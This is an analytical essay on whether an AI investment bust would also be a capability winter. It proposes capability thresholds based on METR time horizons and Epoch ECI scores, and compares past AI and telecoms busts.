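# Whether an AI investment bust would be a capability winter

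## AI winters, and how AI development is paid for today

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it collapse. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, gives the common definition as a stage in past hype cycles "when enthusiasm waned and investment dried up". That definition leaves out whether the technology keeps improving. For a long time the omission hardly mattered, because funders usually withdrew after AI had failed to deliver what its promoters had promised.

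An investment bust and a capability winter can each happen without the other. Suppose that investment in AI halves and some well-known companies go under, but the next models are still better than the last. Someone who had lent money to build data centres would surely call this a winter, while a programmer who uses the models every day might notice only a change in price. Part of that disagreement is about what "winter" means, and agreeing on a definition would settle it. The rest is about how much the improvement of AI systems depends on the money now going into them, and how soon that improvement would slow if the money went away.

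### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "AI winter" was already in use in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel discussion on the field's prospects at its annual conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project makes no progress, every start-up goes out of business, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he thought the scenario was unlikely. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column for Communications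 of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh traces the image to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about the large companies that were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to officials at the top of the Defense Department, and research funding to suffer. But by "dark ages" he meant a period of plentiful funding and little progress, the reverse of the case at issue now. A representative of the Pentagon's research agency had told him that it had more money to spend than there were researchers to spend it on, and Schank thought that start-ups and contract work were drawing people away from science altogether.

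Some later accounts credit the warning to both Schank and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. For example, Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, cites Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of the field for the claim that both men spoke of a winter in the 1970s. But Minsky was not on the 1984 panel, and the transcript mentions him only because another speaker had met him at a seminar earlier that week. He may have given his warning elsewhere.

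The past "AI winters" usually refer to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Haigh accepts the later one, which he thinks lasted two decades, but denies the earlier one. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he shows that membership of a leading professional group for AI nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, despite losses at a few elite laboratories.

### From money to a better model

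Making and running a modern AI system takes a huge amount of computing power, or "compute", and most of the money is spent on it. Capital expenditure (capex), or spending on assets that last for years, buys specialised chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. Some of the compute serves customers, since every chatbot answer uses chip time. The rest is R&D compute, which researchers use to test ideas in small experiments, train large models on huge amounts of data, and refine those models afterwards.

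The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training, known as post-training. One such technique lets a model use more compute to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Larger initial training runs still help too. All of these methods need chips, and AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, betting that compute will remain important.

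Better methods multiply what the chips can do. If researchers find a more efficient way to train, the same hardware yields a more capable model. Forecasters often write this as a product:

effective compute = R&D compute × efficiency of methods

If a developer's R&D compute grows by only 10% in a year while its methods become twice as efficient (both figures are invented), it can build a model that, with the previous year's methods, would have needed 2.2 times the compute it had then. A cut in spending therefore does not lead directly to an equal cut in capability. But it can also slow gains in efficiency, because researchers find many of their better methods by running experiments, and a laboratory short of chips runs fewer of them.

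Four kinds of company pay for AI development. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google. Meta is grouped with them because of how much it spends. They pay for data centres and the chips inside, some for their own use and some to rent out. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that buy AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and make their money by renting them out. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pay for researchers, data and, above all, time on chips, much of it in other companies' data centres. They cover these costs with money from customers and investors. Chipmakers, of which Nvidia is the best known, pay to design chips and have them manufactured, and earn that money back from the other companies' capital spending.

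The categories overlap. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains its own models. Adding up announcements from all four kinds of company can also count the same dollar several times, because an investor gives it to a developer, the developer pays it to a neocloud as rent, and the neocloud spends it on chips. Broad market totals also include products that do little to make the next model better. Goldman reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide AI spending would pass $2 trillion in 2026, but that sum includes smartphones and personal computers with AI features.

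### Four things that can fall

Talk of an AI crash tends to run together four quantities that behave quite differently.

Share prices reflect what investors will pay today for a claim on future profits. A sell-off leaves existing chips working, but it matters for AI development if a company had planned to raise money by selling shares, or if lenders become wary at the same time.

Investment is the money companies spend on new data centres, chips and research in a given year. It may not fall during a sell-off, because orders and building contracts run for years, and it can fall without one if managers change their plans. A financing bust is a large and lasting fall in investment.

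Installed compute is the stock of AI chips in use. It grows as long as investment adds more chips than wear and obsolescence remove, so it can keep growing while investment falls. In another hypothetical example, an industry has 100 units of installed compute, retires a fifth of its stock each year, and has been buying 60 new units a year.

| Purchases per year | Stock now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
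|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no cut) | 100 | 140 | 172 | 198 |
| 30 (cut by half) | 100 | 110 | 118 | 124 |
| 15 (cut by three quarters) | 100 | 95 | 91 | 88 |

If purchases halve, the stock still grows, but much more slowly. It shrinks in the first year only if purchases fall by more than two thirds, to below the 20 units that the industry retires. In practice, newer chips do more work per dollar, which offsets part of the cut, while a bankrupt owner's chips may sit idle until someone buys them.

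The rate of improvement is how much better the best AI systems become each year. People often confuse this rate with the level of capability. If the rate falls by half, next year's models are still better than this year's, and existing models are as capable as before. A lasting fall in the rate is a capability slowdown, and a sufficiently deep and long slowdown is a capability winter.

A financial shock would normally move down this list, from share prices to investment, chips, and then the pace of research, with some weakening and delay at each step. The effect can also run in the other direction, since investors might notice and sell if models stopped improving. A forecaster who looked only at share prices could not tell the two cases apart.

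### Two measures of capability

To see whether the rate of improvement has fallen, one needs a measure of it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, supplies the best-known one, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers first timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps, they ran each model about eight times on each task and then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

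p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a flatter curve the gap is wider. Neither number is the time for which the model itself works. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model should manage about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

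In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. In the spring of 2026, METR's running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as the tasks could then measure. The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises annual growth from about 3.3 times to eight times.

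But equal proportional gains in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A change in doubling time can reflect the mix of tasks as well as the pace of research.

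The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, but an index can keep measuring progress by including harder tests. ECI points have no natural meaning, unlike minutes or hours, so the score is useful mainly for tracking how many points the best models gain in a year and whether that number is changing.

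In the latest such reading, METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate on Anthropic's benchmark index as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, identifies the index as the ECI (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI). METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. Chips are still needed, because running AI for research also takes compute. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful.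 The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

Both measures favour tasks that a computer can mark. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgment, and that METR's staff, for example, found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply, and that this gap is widening. If the gap is widening, the time horizon could keep doubling on schedule after progress on real work had slowed. A constant gap would matter little here, because a measure that always overstates capability by the same factor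 still shows the right growth rate.

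## Choosing a test for a winter

"AI winter" can mean that funding has disappeared, that people are leaving the field, that customers have lost interest, or that AI systems have stopped improving. These can happen separately, so anyone who has to judge whether a winter has begun, such as a forecaster or the referee of a bet, needs to choose a test beforehand.

### Four tests

Under a funding test, AI is in a winter when investment in it, adjusted for inflation, drops by half or more and stays down for two years. This test comes closest to ordinary usage. Goldman's October 2025 definition has no numbers, and these thresholds are one way to supply them. They exclude a single bad year, and they exclude a sell-off like the one in autumn 2026 unless companies follow it with deep and lasting cuts in spending. In a fast-growing industry, though, a fall by half is less dramatic than it sounds. If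 spending doubled last year, halving it only returns it to the level of the year before.

A participation test counts the people AI companies hire, the students who choose the subject and the researchers who attend conferences. Few writers propose it outright. Fenollosa (2025), in *The end of the winters*, a post on his science and computing blog, comes close when he recalls that earlier winters gutted research groups. Thomas Haigh relies on something like it when he uses membership figures to deny that there was a winter in the 1970s. But headcounts can fall even when research does not slow. If researchers renamed their projects, as in Drew McDermott's worst case, the number of "AI researchers" would fall although their work continued. And now that AI does part of the research, a laboratory might hire fewer people and still make faster progress.

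A use test measures whether revenue and the number of users are shrinking. Corporate buyers and the analysts who advise them tend to think in these terms. Goldman reported that many company projects were stuck in "pilot purgatory" and that buyers were questioning what they had got for their money. She also cited her colleague Jeremy Kahn's view that past winters started when research exposed the limits of a technique, when adoption failed or, most often, when both happened. Her interviewees disagreed about what the stalled projects meant. Rowan Curran of Forrester, a research firm, thought clients were adjusting to overblown promises without pulling back, while Steve Hall of ISG, an advisory firm, saw the pilots as the ordinary testing that comes before a large purchase. In either case, slow adoption alone is not a winter on this test, because use has to shrink. The test should also require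 users and revenue to fall together. If the price of AI halves and people use 50% more of it, revenue drops by a quarter even though use has grown.

Under the capability test, a winter is a collapse in the rate at which the best systems improve. The test suits people who have to plan for what AI will be able to do, such as those working on AI safety or defences against misuse. Croucher (2026) sets no threshold but relies on the same distinction in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, a Newsweek analysis: "What is bad for AI's investors is not necessarily bad for AI."

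Fenollosa goes further and rejects the word "winter" even for the aftermath of a burst bubble. He thinks company valuations are inflated but a new winter is practically impossible, and he proposes the name "AI autumn" instead. In his account, the earlier winters came because grand promises failed and left researchers with mostly useless models. Today's models already do useful work, and he expects them to keep doing it for decades even if they never improve by even 1%. He compares the moment to the American railroad bubble because the infrastructure would remain if some of the companies vanished. He adds that weaker demand for chips might make them cheaper for everyone else.

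This argument is fairly convincing about use, but it cannot rule out a capability winter, since models that never improved by even 1% would be in an extreme one. Fenollosa separately argues that researchers short of money would turn to more efficient designs and build smaller models with the same power. They might, but such models would make AI cheaper without, by themselves, advancing the best systems.

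### Investment against capability

Funding and capability are the two tests that matter most here, because a bust could so easily separate them. Crossing them gives four cases.

| | Capability advances | Capability stalls |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment holds** | Boom | Capability winter without a bust |
| **Investment falls** | Financing bust without a capability winter | Financing bust and capability winter together |

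In a boom, companies keep building data centres and each year's best model does things the previous year's could not. Individual firms still fail and share prices still fall some weeks, but people have little reason to call it a winter.

If investment holds while capability stalls, companies keep buying chips but new models hardly differ from old ones. This is close to the "dark ages" that Roger Schank feared in 1984. Customers might not notice for some time, because products can become cheaper and more convenient even if the underlying models don't become more capable. The situation probably wouldn't last, because investors are paying for better models and will eventually demand them.

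When investment and capability progress both fall, the period is a winter under all the usual definitions. Funding dries up, laboratories shrink, and the best models barely improve over two years. It would still be worth finding out which fell first. If research failed and the money then left, new money might achieve little, but if research slowed because laboratories could no longer pay for chips, it might recover once the money returned.

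In the remaining case, investment falls but capability advances. Lenders take losses, some developers merge or close, and half-finished data centres stand empty. The surviving developers use chips that have already been paid for, and release models that are clearly better than any from before the crash. It is debatable whether this counts as an AI winter.

Common usage supports calling an investment bust a winter, since Goldman's definition and much of McDermott's worst case concern money and interest in the field. People who lost their AI jobs in a crash would find it odd to hear that there had been no winter because a benchmark score had gone up. A crash would also end valuable work that the record score doesn't measure, such as a small company fitting AI to the needs of one trade or a university group exploring an approach that the big developers ignore.

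A more troubling argument for calling a bust a winter is that the damage to capability might come late, because each year's models draw on research funded earlier. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) barely moved for much of 2023 and 2024, then jumped when developers released reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. If funders had withdrawn during the flat stretch, the work behind those models might have stopped or taken years longer, and that year's scores would not have shown the loss. A test that measures only current capability may therefore miss the damage while laboratories abandon the research that later models depend on.

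The argument against calling an investment bust a "winter" is that the word could lead people to make bad decisions. In the past, a winter usually meant that the technology had disappointed, and many people will assume the same again. A government office that deals with AI-assisted hacking might shrink. A hospital might put off deciding how to use the next generation of tools because it doesn't expect one. If AI systems were still improving at their old rate, both would discover their mistake only when the better systems arrived.

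Forecasters should give this danger more weight than customary usage. The term "financing bust" already covers the lost money, jobs and projects, without implying that the systems have stopped improving. The argument that the damage would come late is a prediction about capability, so it is a reason to keep measuring capability for several years after a bust. If the prediction is right, the capability test will eventually show the damage. A historian who later calls the whole episode an AI winter will be following normal usage, but should say whether the systems kept improving.

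### The false winter of 2023 and 2024

The capability test needs a number, and the flat stretch just mentioned shows how easily a reasonable-looking number can go wrong. In Epoch AI's table of record scores, which uses data from 1 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an ECI score of 126.2. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had the best score, 127.6. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led for 352 days, while no other model up to June 2026 led for more than 98. Epoch counts a lead as over once another model scores even slightly higher, and Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by only 0.3 points.

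Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes 2023 as a year in which the computing power of newly sold AI chips surged, so a lack of money was not the problem. Investment and capability were diverging, but in the opposite direction from the one people fear after a crash.

In the year before GPT-4's release, the best score rose by about 7 points, although scores for models from before 2023 are rough. Suppose a judge had measured progress from the day of the release and compared it with that pace.

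| Up to | Best score | Gain since GPT-4 | Gain per year | Share of earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 18% |
| Early September 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 35% |
| End of March 2025 | 144.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 125% |

If the judge had waited only one year and used a threshold of one quarter, they would have declared a capability winter in spring 2024. The best score rose by 17 points within the next twelve months. With a threshold of one half, the judge would still have been declaring a winter in early September 2024, days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. With a two-year wait, neither threshold produces a false alarm.

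Measurement error could account for part of the flat stretch. Epoch's 90% ranges are 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the true gain may have been zero or several points. The starting date matters even more. In an earlier edition of the table, the gain over one year is about 8 points if the window opens the day before GPT-4's release and less than 1 point if it opens on the day itself. Using a longer window reduces this problem, as does fitting a line through all the record scores instead of subtracting the first from the last.

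### A working threshold

Epoch AI did fit such lines to record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It used two straight segments, joined at the point that best fit the data. In the best fit, the top score rises by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an 85% increase in pace (90% in Epoch's headline). These estimates are imprecise. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 11 points for the earlier pace and from 13 to 18 for the later one, and the pace could have changed at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. In its later analysis, with data up to September 2026, Epoch found steady growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

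If progress fell to 8 points a year, that would be a serious capability slowdown, and a company that had borrowed money expecting faster progress might not survive it. But the field would only be back at the pace of the years that produced ChatGPT and GPT-4, and hardly anyone would call those years a winter. The threshold should therefore be well below half the recent rate.

A quarter of 14 to 15.5 points is between 3.5 and 3.9. Rounding up, a working definition of a capability winter is a period of at least two years in which the best AI systems gain less than about 4 ECI points a year. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. At 14 points a year, the best model of September 2028 would score about 194. A best score below 174 then would mean a capability winter, and a score of 180 would mean a severe slowdown.

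The same rule works for METR's time horizon. Because the horizon grows by doubling, its growth rate is the number of doublings per year, and a quarter of that rate means a doubling time four times as long. If the recent doubling time is four months, a capability winter begins when the doubling time reaches 16 months.

A threshold of one half would change the classification of a wide range of outcomes. Progress would count as a winter if it fell below about 7 ECI points a year, or if the doubling time exceeded eight months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time since 2019 was seven months, which is only slightly faster. Epoch found that non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained 6 points a year. A return to that pace would therefore count as a winter, even though it was the pace during one of the field's great booms.

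The threshold of a quarter is still a choice, since a third would also have avoided a false alarm by September 2024, though narrowly. The two-year requirement is based on hindsight about a single episode, and the next harmless plateau may last longer. Waiting that long also has a drawback, because after the first year a judge can say only that progress is on course for a capability winter, and people may have to act before the second year ends.

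A judge also has to choose, before the bust, which earlier rate to compare against. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before shows why this matters. If the whole field had sped up to 28 points a year, the threshold for a winter, at a quarter of that rate, would be 7 points. A later gain of 5 points a year would then count as a winter compared with the faster period but only a slowdown compared with the older one. A short burst of speed just before a crash should not set the standard alone, and using the average of the two years before the crash would reduce its effect.

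The choice of index is also partly a matter of taste. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI. The writer Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear account of how it differs from Epoch's, but his best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks in which a model acts on its own over many steps, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. The mix of tasks can change which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's overall index and its mathematics index, but on software engineering it scores 164 against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

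The choice of test can change the measured pace as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trend lines on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, all centred on programming and mathematics. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line. However, only about a year of that data came from before the reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Models are also easier to train in subjects where a computer can mark the answers, so the ECI might keep climbing while other abilities stall. Anyone interested in medicine or law would need a measure of those abilities.

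Even a capability winter would leave room for visible gains. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected result for a model with a given ECI score. Where the curve is steep, a small rise in ECI produces a large rise in the benchmark result. A gain of 8 ECI points over two years might then turn a poor result into a good one, and a user who cared about that kind of task would not notice the winter.

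### One company, one country or the whole field

For most purposes, the capability test should follow the best model released by any company. The lead changes hands too often for one company to represent the field. After GPT-4, 17 models took the top place by June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0, one point behind the leader. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, a gain of 4 points, while the best score had risen by nearly 15. Someone who tracked only Meta would have seen a slowdown that did not occur in the field as a whole.

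A single company's results can also mislead in the other direction. The website Globaia notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is higher than the company's own, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Such a figure may be an early sign of what the public record will show months later, or it may show only that one laboratory is doing well.

Countries are a harder case, since a bust might hit the United States much more than China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed during 2025. Epoch's scores suggest that a small but definite gap remains. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that an American model had passed in March. If only American progress stopped, China's developers would take the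 lead within months, and the world's best score would soon start rising again. But Chinese progress might also slow if those developers had been learning from American models.

A minister or an investor may have good reason to ask about only one country, and then both sides of the grid should cover that country. Comparing American investment with the world's best model could show a bust with continuing progress when all the progress was happening elsewhere. Whatever the scope, a record of released models can miss a developer's best system, which the developer may hold back because it is unsafe or because it is more valuable inside the laboratory than on sale. The public score would then stall while capability kept growing, so anyone declaring a capability winter should first ask whether developers have been withholding models that outsiders could not test.

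## What earlier busts did to technical progress

Nobody kept an index of AI capability in 1974 or 1988, so a judge cannot apply the threshold of a quarter of the earlier pace to past AI winters. The best substitutes are measurements from the time, such as how many words a speech recogniser could handle or how much traffic a network carried. Five episodes are documented well enough to compare: the public funding cuts of the 1970s, the collapse of the market for expert systems in the late 1980s, the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2003, the bankruptcies among solar manufacturers from 2011 to 2013, and the technology slump of 2022. For each, a forecaster would want to know who paid, how far and for how long funding fell, how the technical measure changed during that time, and what survived for later use.

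### The cuts of the 1970s

Early AI research had very few funders. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later renamed DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, according to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Haigh thinks the field was vulnerable because so much of its work was concentrated in a few laboratories and needed large, expensive computers, and perhaps above all because it had produced little that companies might want to buy. American funding for machine translation had already dried up after a damning official report in 1966.

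Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a report from the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, which appeared in 1973. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's controversial laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of practical work on automation and of research on the brain, but he opposed funding the attempt to unite them in a single science of machine intelligence. According to *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003), the report persuaded the government to end support for AI at nearly all British universities. Haigh finds it unclear whether an attack on one laboratory set off a wider collapse. Lighthill's standard was severe. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, later recalled objecting in a 1974 debate that a century of research had not fully explained turbulence either, to which Lighthill replied that it was time to give up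 on turbulence.

In the United States, the purpose of AI funding changed more than the amount. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a direct military use, and a 1973 law applied a similar restriction specifically to DARPA. After the Lighthill report, the department set up its own panel to assess DARPA's AI work. DARPA then moved funds away from robotics, which hurt SRI, a Californian institute that had committed heavily to robots. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. Researchers there mainly had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

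Membership figures also count against a general collapse. The AI group whose growth Haigh cites went from 1,241 members to 3,500 in five years, while its parent, the main American society for computer scientists, grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. They are weaker evidence about the quality of research, because a few laboratories did much of the leading work, and any slowdown in DARPA's funding hurt those laboratories most.

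Speech recognition provides the closest thing to a technical measure. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to a programme on continuous speech. The official in charge wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers proposed 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Five years later, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came close to the revised target and may have beaten it. But nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, and people inside and outside DARPA disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years the official had intended, and did not resume large-scale speech research until 1984.

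IBM kept working on speech recognition in the meantime. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a purely statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon, joined the company in 1975. Their program there could recognise 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode one sentence. By 1984, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, IBM had a system that reliably transcribed speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. The test conditions differed too much to calculate an exact rate of progress, but the field clearly advanced during eight years in which its largest public sponsor was mostly absent.

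### The bust of the late 1980s

Public and private money both funded AI's next boom. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applies rules engineers write after interviewing a human specialist. The computer manufacturer DEC used the best-known one, XCON, to turn customers' orders into specifications for the factory. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and some sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, a programming language popular among AI researchers. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years.

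Federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to figures reproduced by the National Research Council. Public funding was therefore still rising in 1987, when the winter is usually said to have begun. However, DARPA's own budget for basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million between 1987 and 1988, the last year in the series, which was an early sign of trouble. For the 1990s, the council reports that DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for some basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. That is a 37% cut before adjusting for inflation, but it covers a single budget line and does not measure the change in all American funding. In 1995, DARPA also put roughly $60 million into an applied programme that included AI.

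The commercial side collapsed faster. Makers of Lisp workstations lost their market when Sun Microsystems and others brought out general-purpose machines that could do the job for less. Companies that bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists found that they needed new specialists to maintain the software. By 1989, according to Haigh's account of the bust in Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and reached the market at about the same time. Companies that sold relational databases, such as Oracle, thrived. A general shortage of investment would have hurt both products, so the problem was probably with expert systems themselves.

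Strategic Computing had similar trouble. Contractors struggled to meet its milestones, and at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle, the programme's showpiece. Its leaders then redirected computer research towards large numerical problems, such as weather modelling. By Haigh's combined count, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Menzies's chart shows attendance at the leading American conference steady from 1995, but far below the peak. Either count makes this a long winter under the participation test.

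Events largely followed Drew McDermott's worst case, published in AI Magazine (1985), though Haigh overstates a little in writing that they did so "just as described". The military vehicle failed, large companies lost interest, and developers renamed rule-based software "business logic". But some start-ups flourished, and Haigh has seen no evidence that established academics left the field in large numbers. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. In some places, fear of another slump lasted longer than the slump did. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) was still warning colleagues that they would escape a repeat only if they took action.

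### What advanced while AI was out of favour

Some of the methods behind today's systems matured in these lean years, often under other names. Neural networks are programs with many adjustable numerical weights, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Leading AI laboratories had largely dropped them by the 1970s, and major funding for them was hard to find until the mid-1980s, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *AI winter*. Backpropagation solved one of their main problems, which was how to determine which weights to change and by how much. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. Paul Werbos discovered the method during those years of scarce funding. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a much more influential version in 1986, at the height of the expert-systems boom, when little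 of the boom's money was going to neural networks.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began applying neural networks to handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, with training data from the US Postal Service. Its researcher Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks, which reuse the same small set of weights across an image, so a network that learns to detect a stroke in one corner can detect it anywhere. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built Bell Labs' technology into machines that read cheques.

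IBM's approach to speech spread too. It used hidden Markov models, which estimate the most likely words partly from how often one word follows another in a large body of text. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released a program for personal computers that transcribed continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA's abandoned vehicle also had a successor of sorts. In 1995, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, whose earlier work DARPA had supported, drove a van across America. It steered itself for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles, while people worked the brake and accelerator.

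Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the old approaches made room for such work. He may be right, but the money for it came from elsewhere. IBM, AT&T and the Postal Service had practical problems to solve and revenue from other business. Computers also became cheaper every year because banks, engineers and households were buying them, so an experiment that was too expensive for a researcher in 1985 might well have been affordable by 1992.

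The losses are harder to see. Grants became scarcer, which left fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs, so some people who might have advanced the field never entered it. Neural networks remained a marginal subject until the 2010s. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students went to Microsoft and within months matched a speech system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. Better funding might have produced that result sooner, or it might have made little difference, because the method needed data and cheap computing power that earlier researchers did not have.

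This evidence does not clearly show that AI capabilities kept advancing through the earlier busts. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes disappointment as the main theme of AI's history before the recent boom, as systems that impressed people on toy problems failed on practical ones. Speech recognition improved a great deal between 1984 and 1997, but the expert systems that had attracted most of the money did not lead to the general intelligence that promoters had promised. An index combining many tasks might have shown a slowdown, but the size of that slowdown would have depended heavily on which tasks it included.

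### The telecoms crash

In telecoms, private investors had funded a technology that plainly worked. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation that made the market very hard to forecast. The forecasts turned out to be badly wrong. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006) reports that employment in the American industry grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001, before the downturn reached it.

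The telecom bust began in 2000, and American carriers roughly halved their capital spending over the next three years. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network of cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The long-distance company WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

Part of the trouble was the false claim, widely repeated during the boom, that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, lists it among the period's most destructive myths. He estimated the traffic on American backbones, the internet's main long-distance links, for December of each year.

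| December | Terabytes per month |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |

Internet traffic was doubling every year, and it doubled again in 2001, well after the crash had begun. In a later paper, Odlyzko found that it was still growing at close to that rate. Over four years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every three months would have multiplied it by about 65,000. A company that expected the faster rate could therefore go bankrupt even though it was right that traffic would keep growing quickly.

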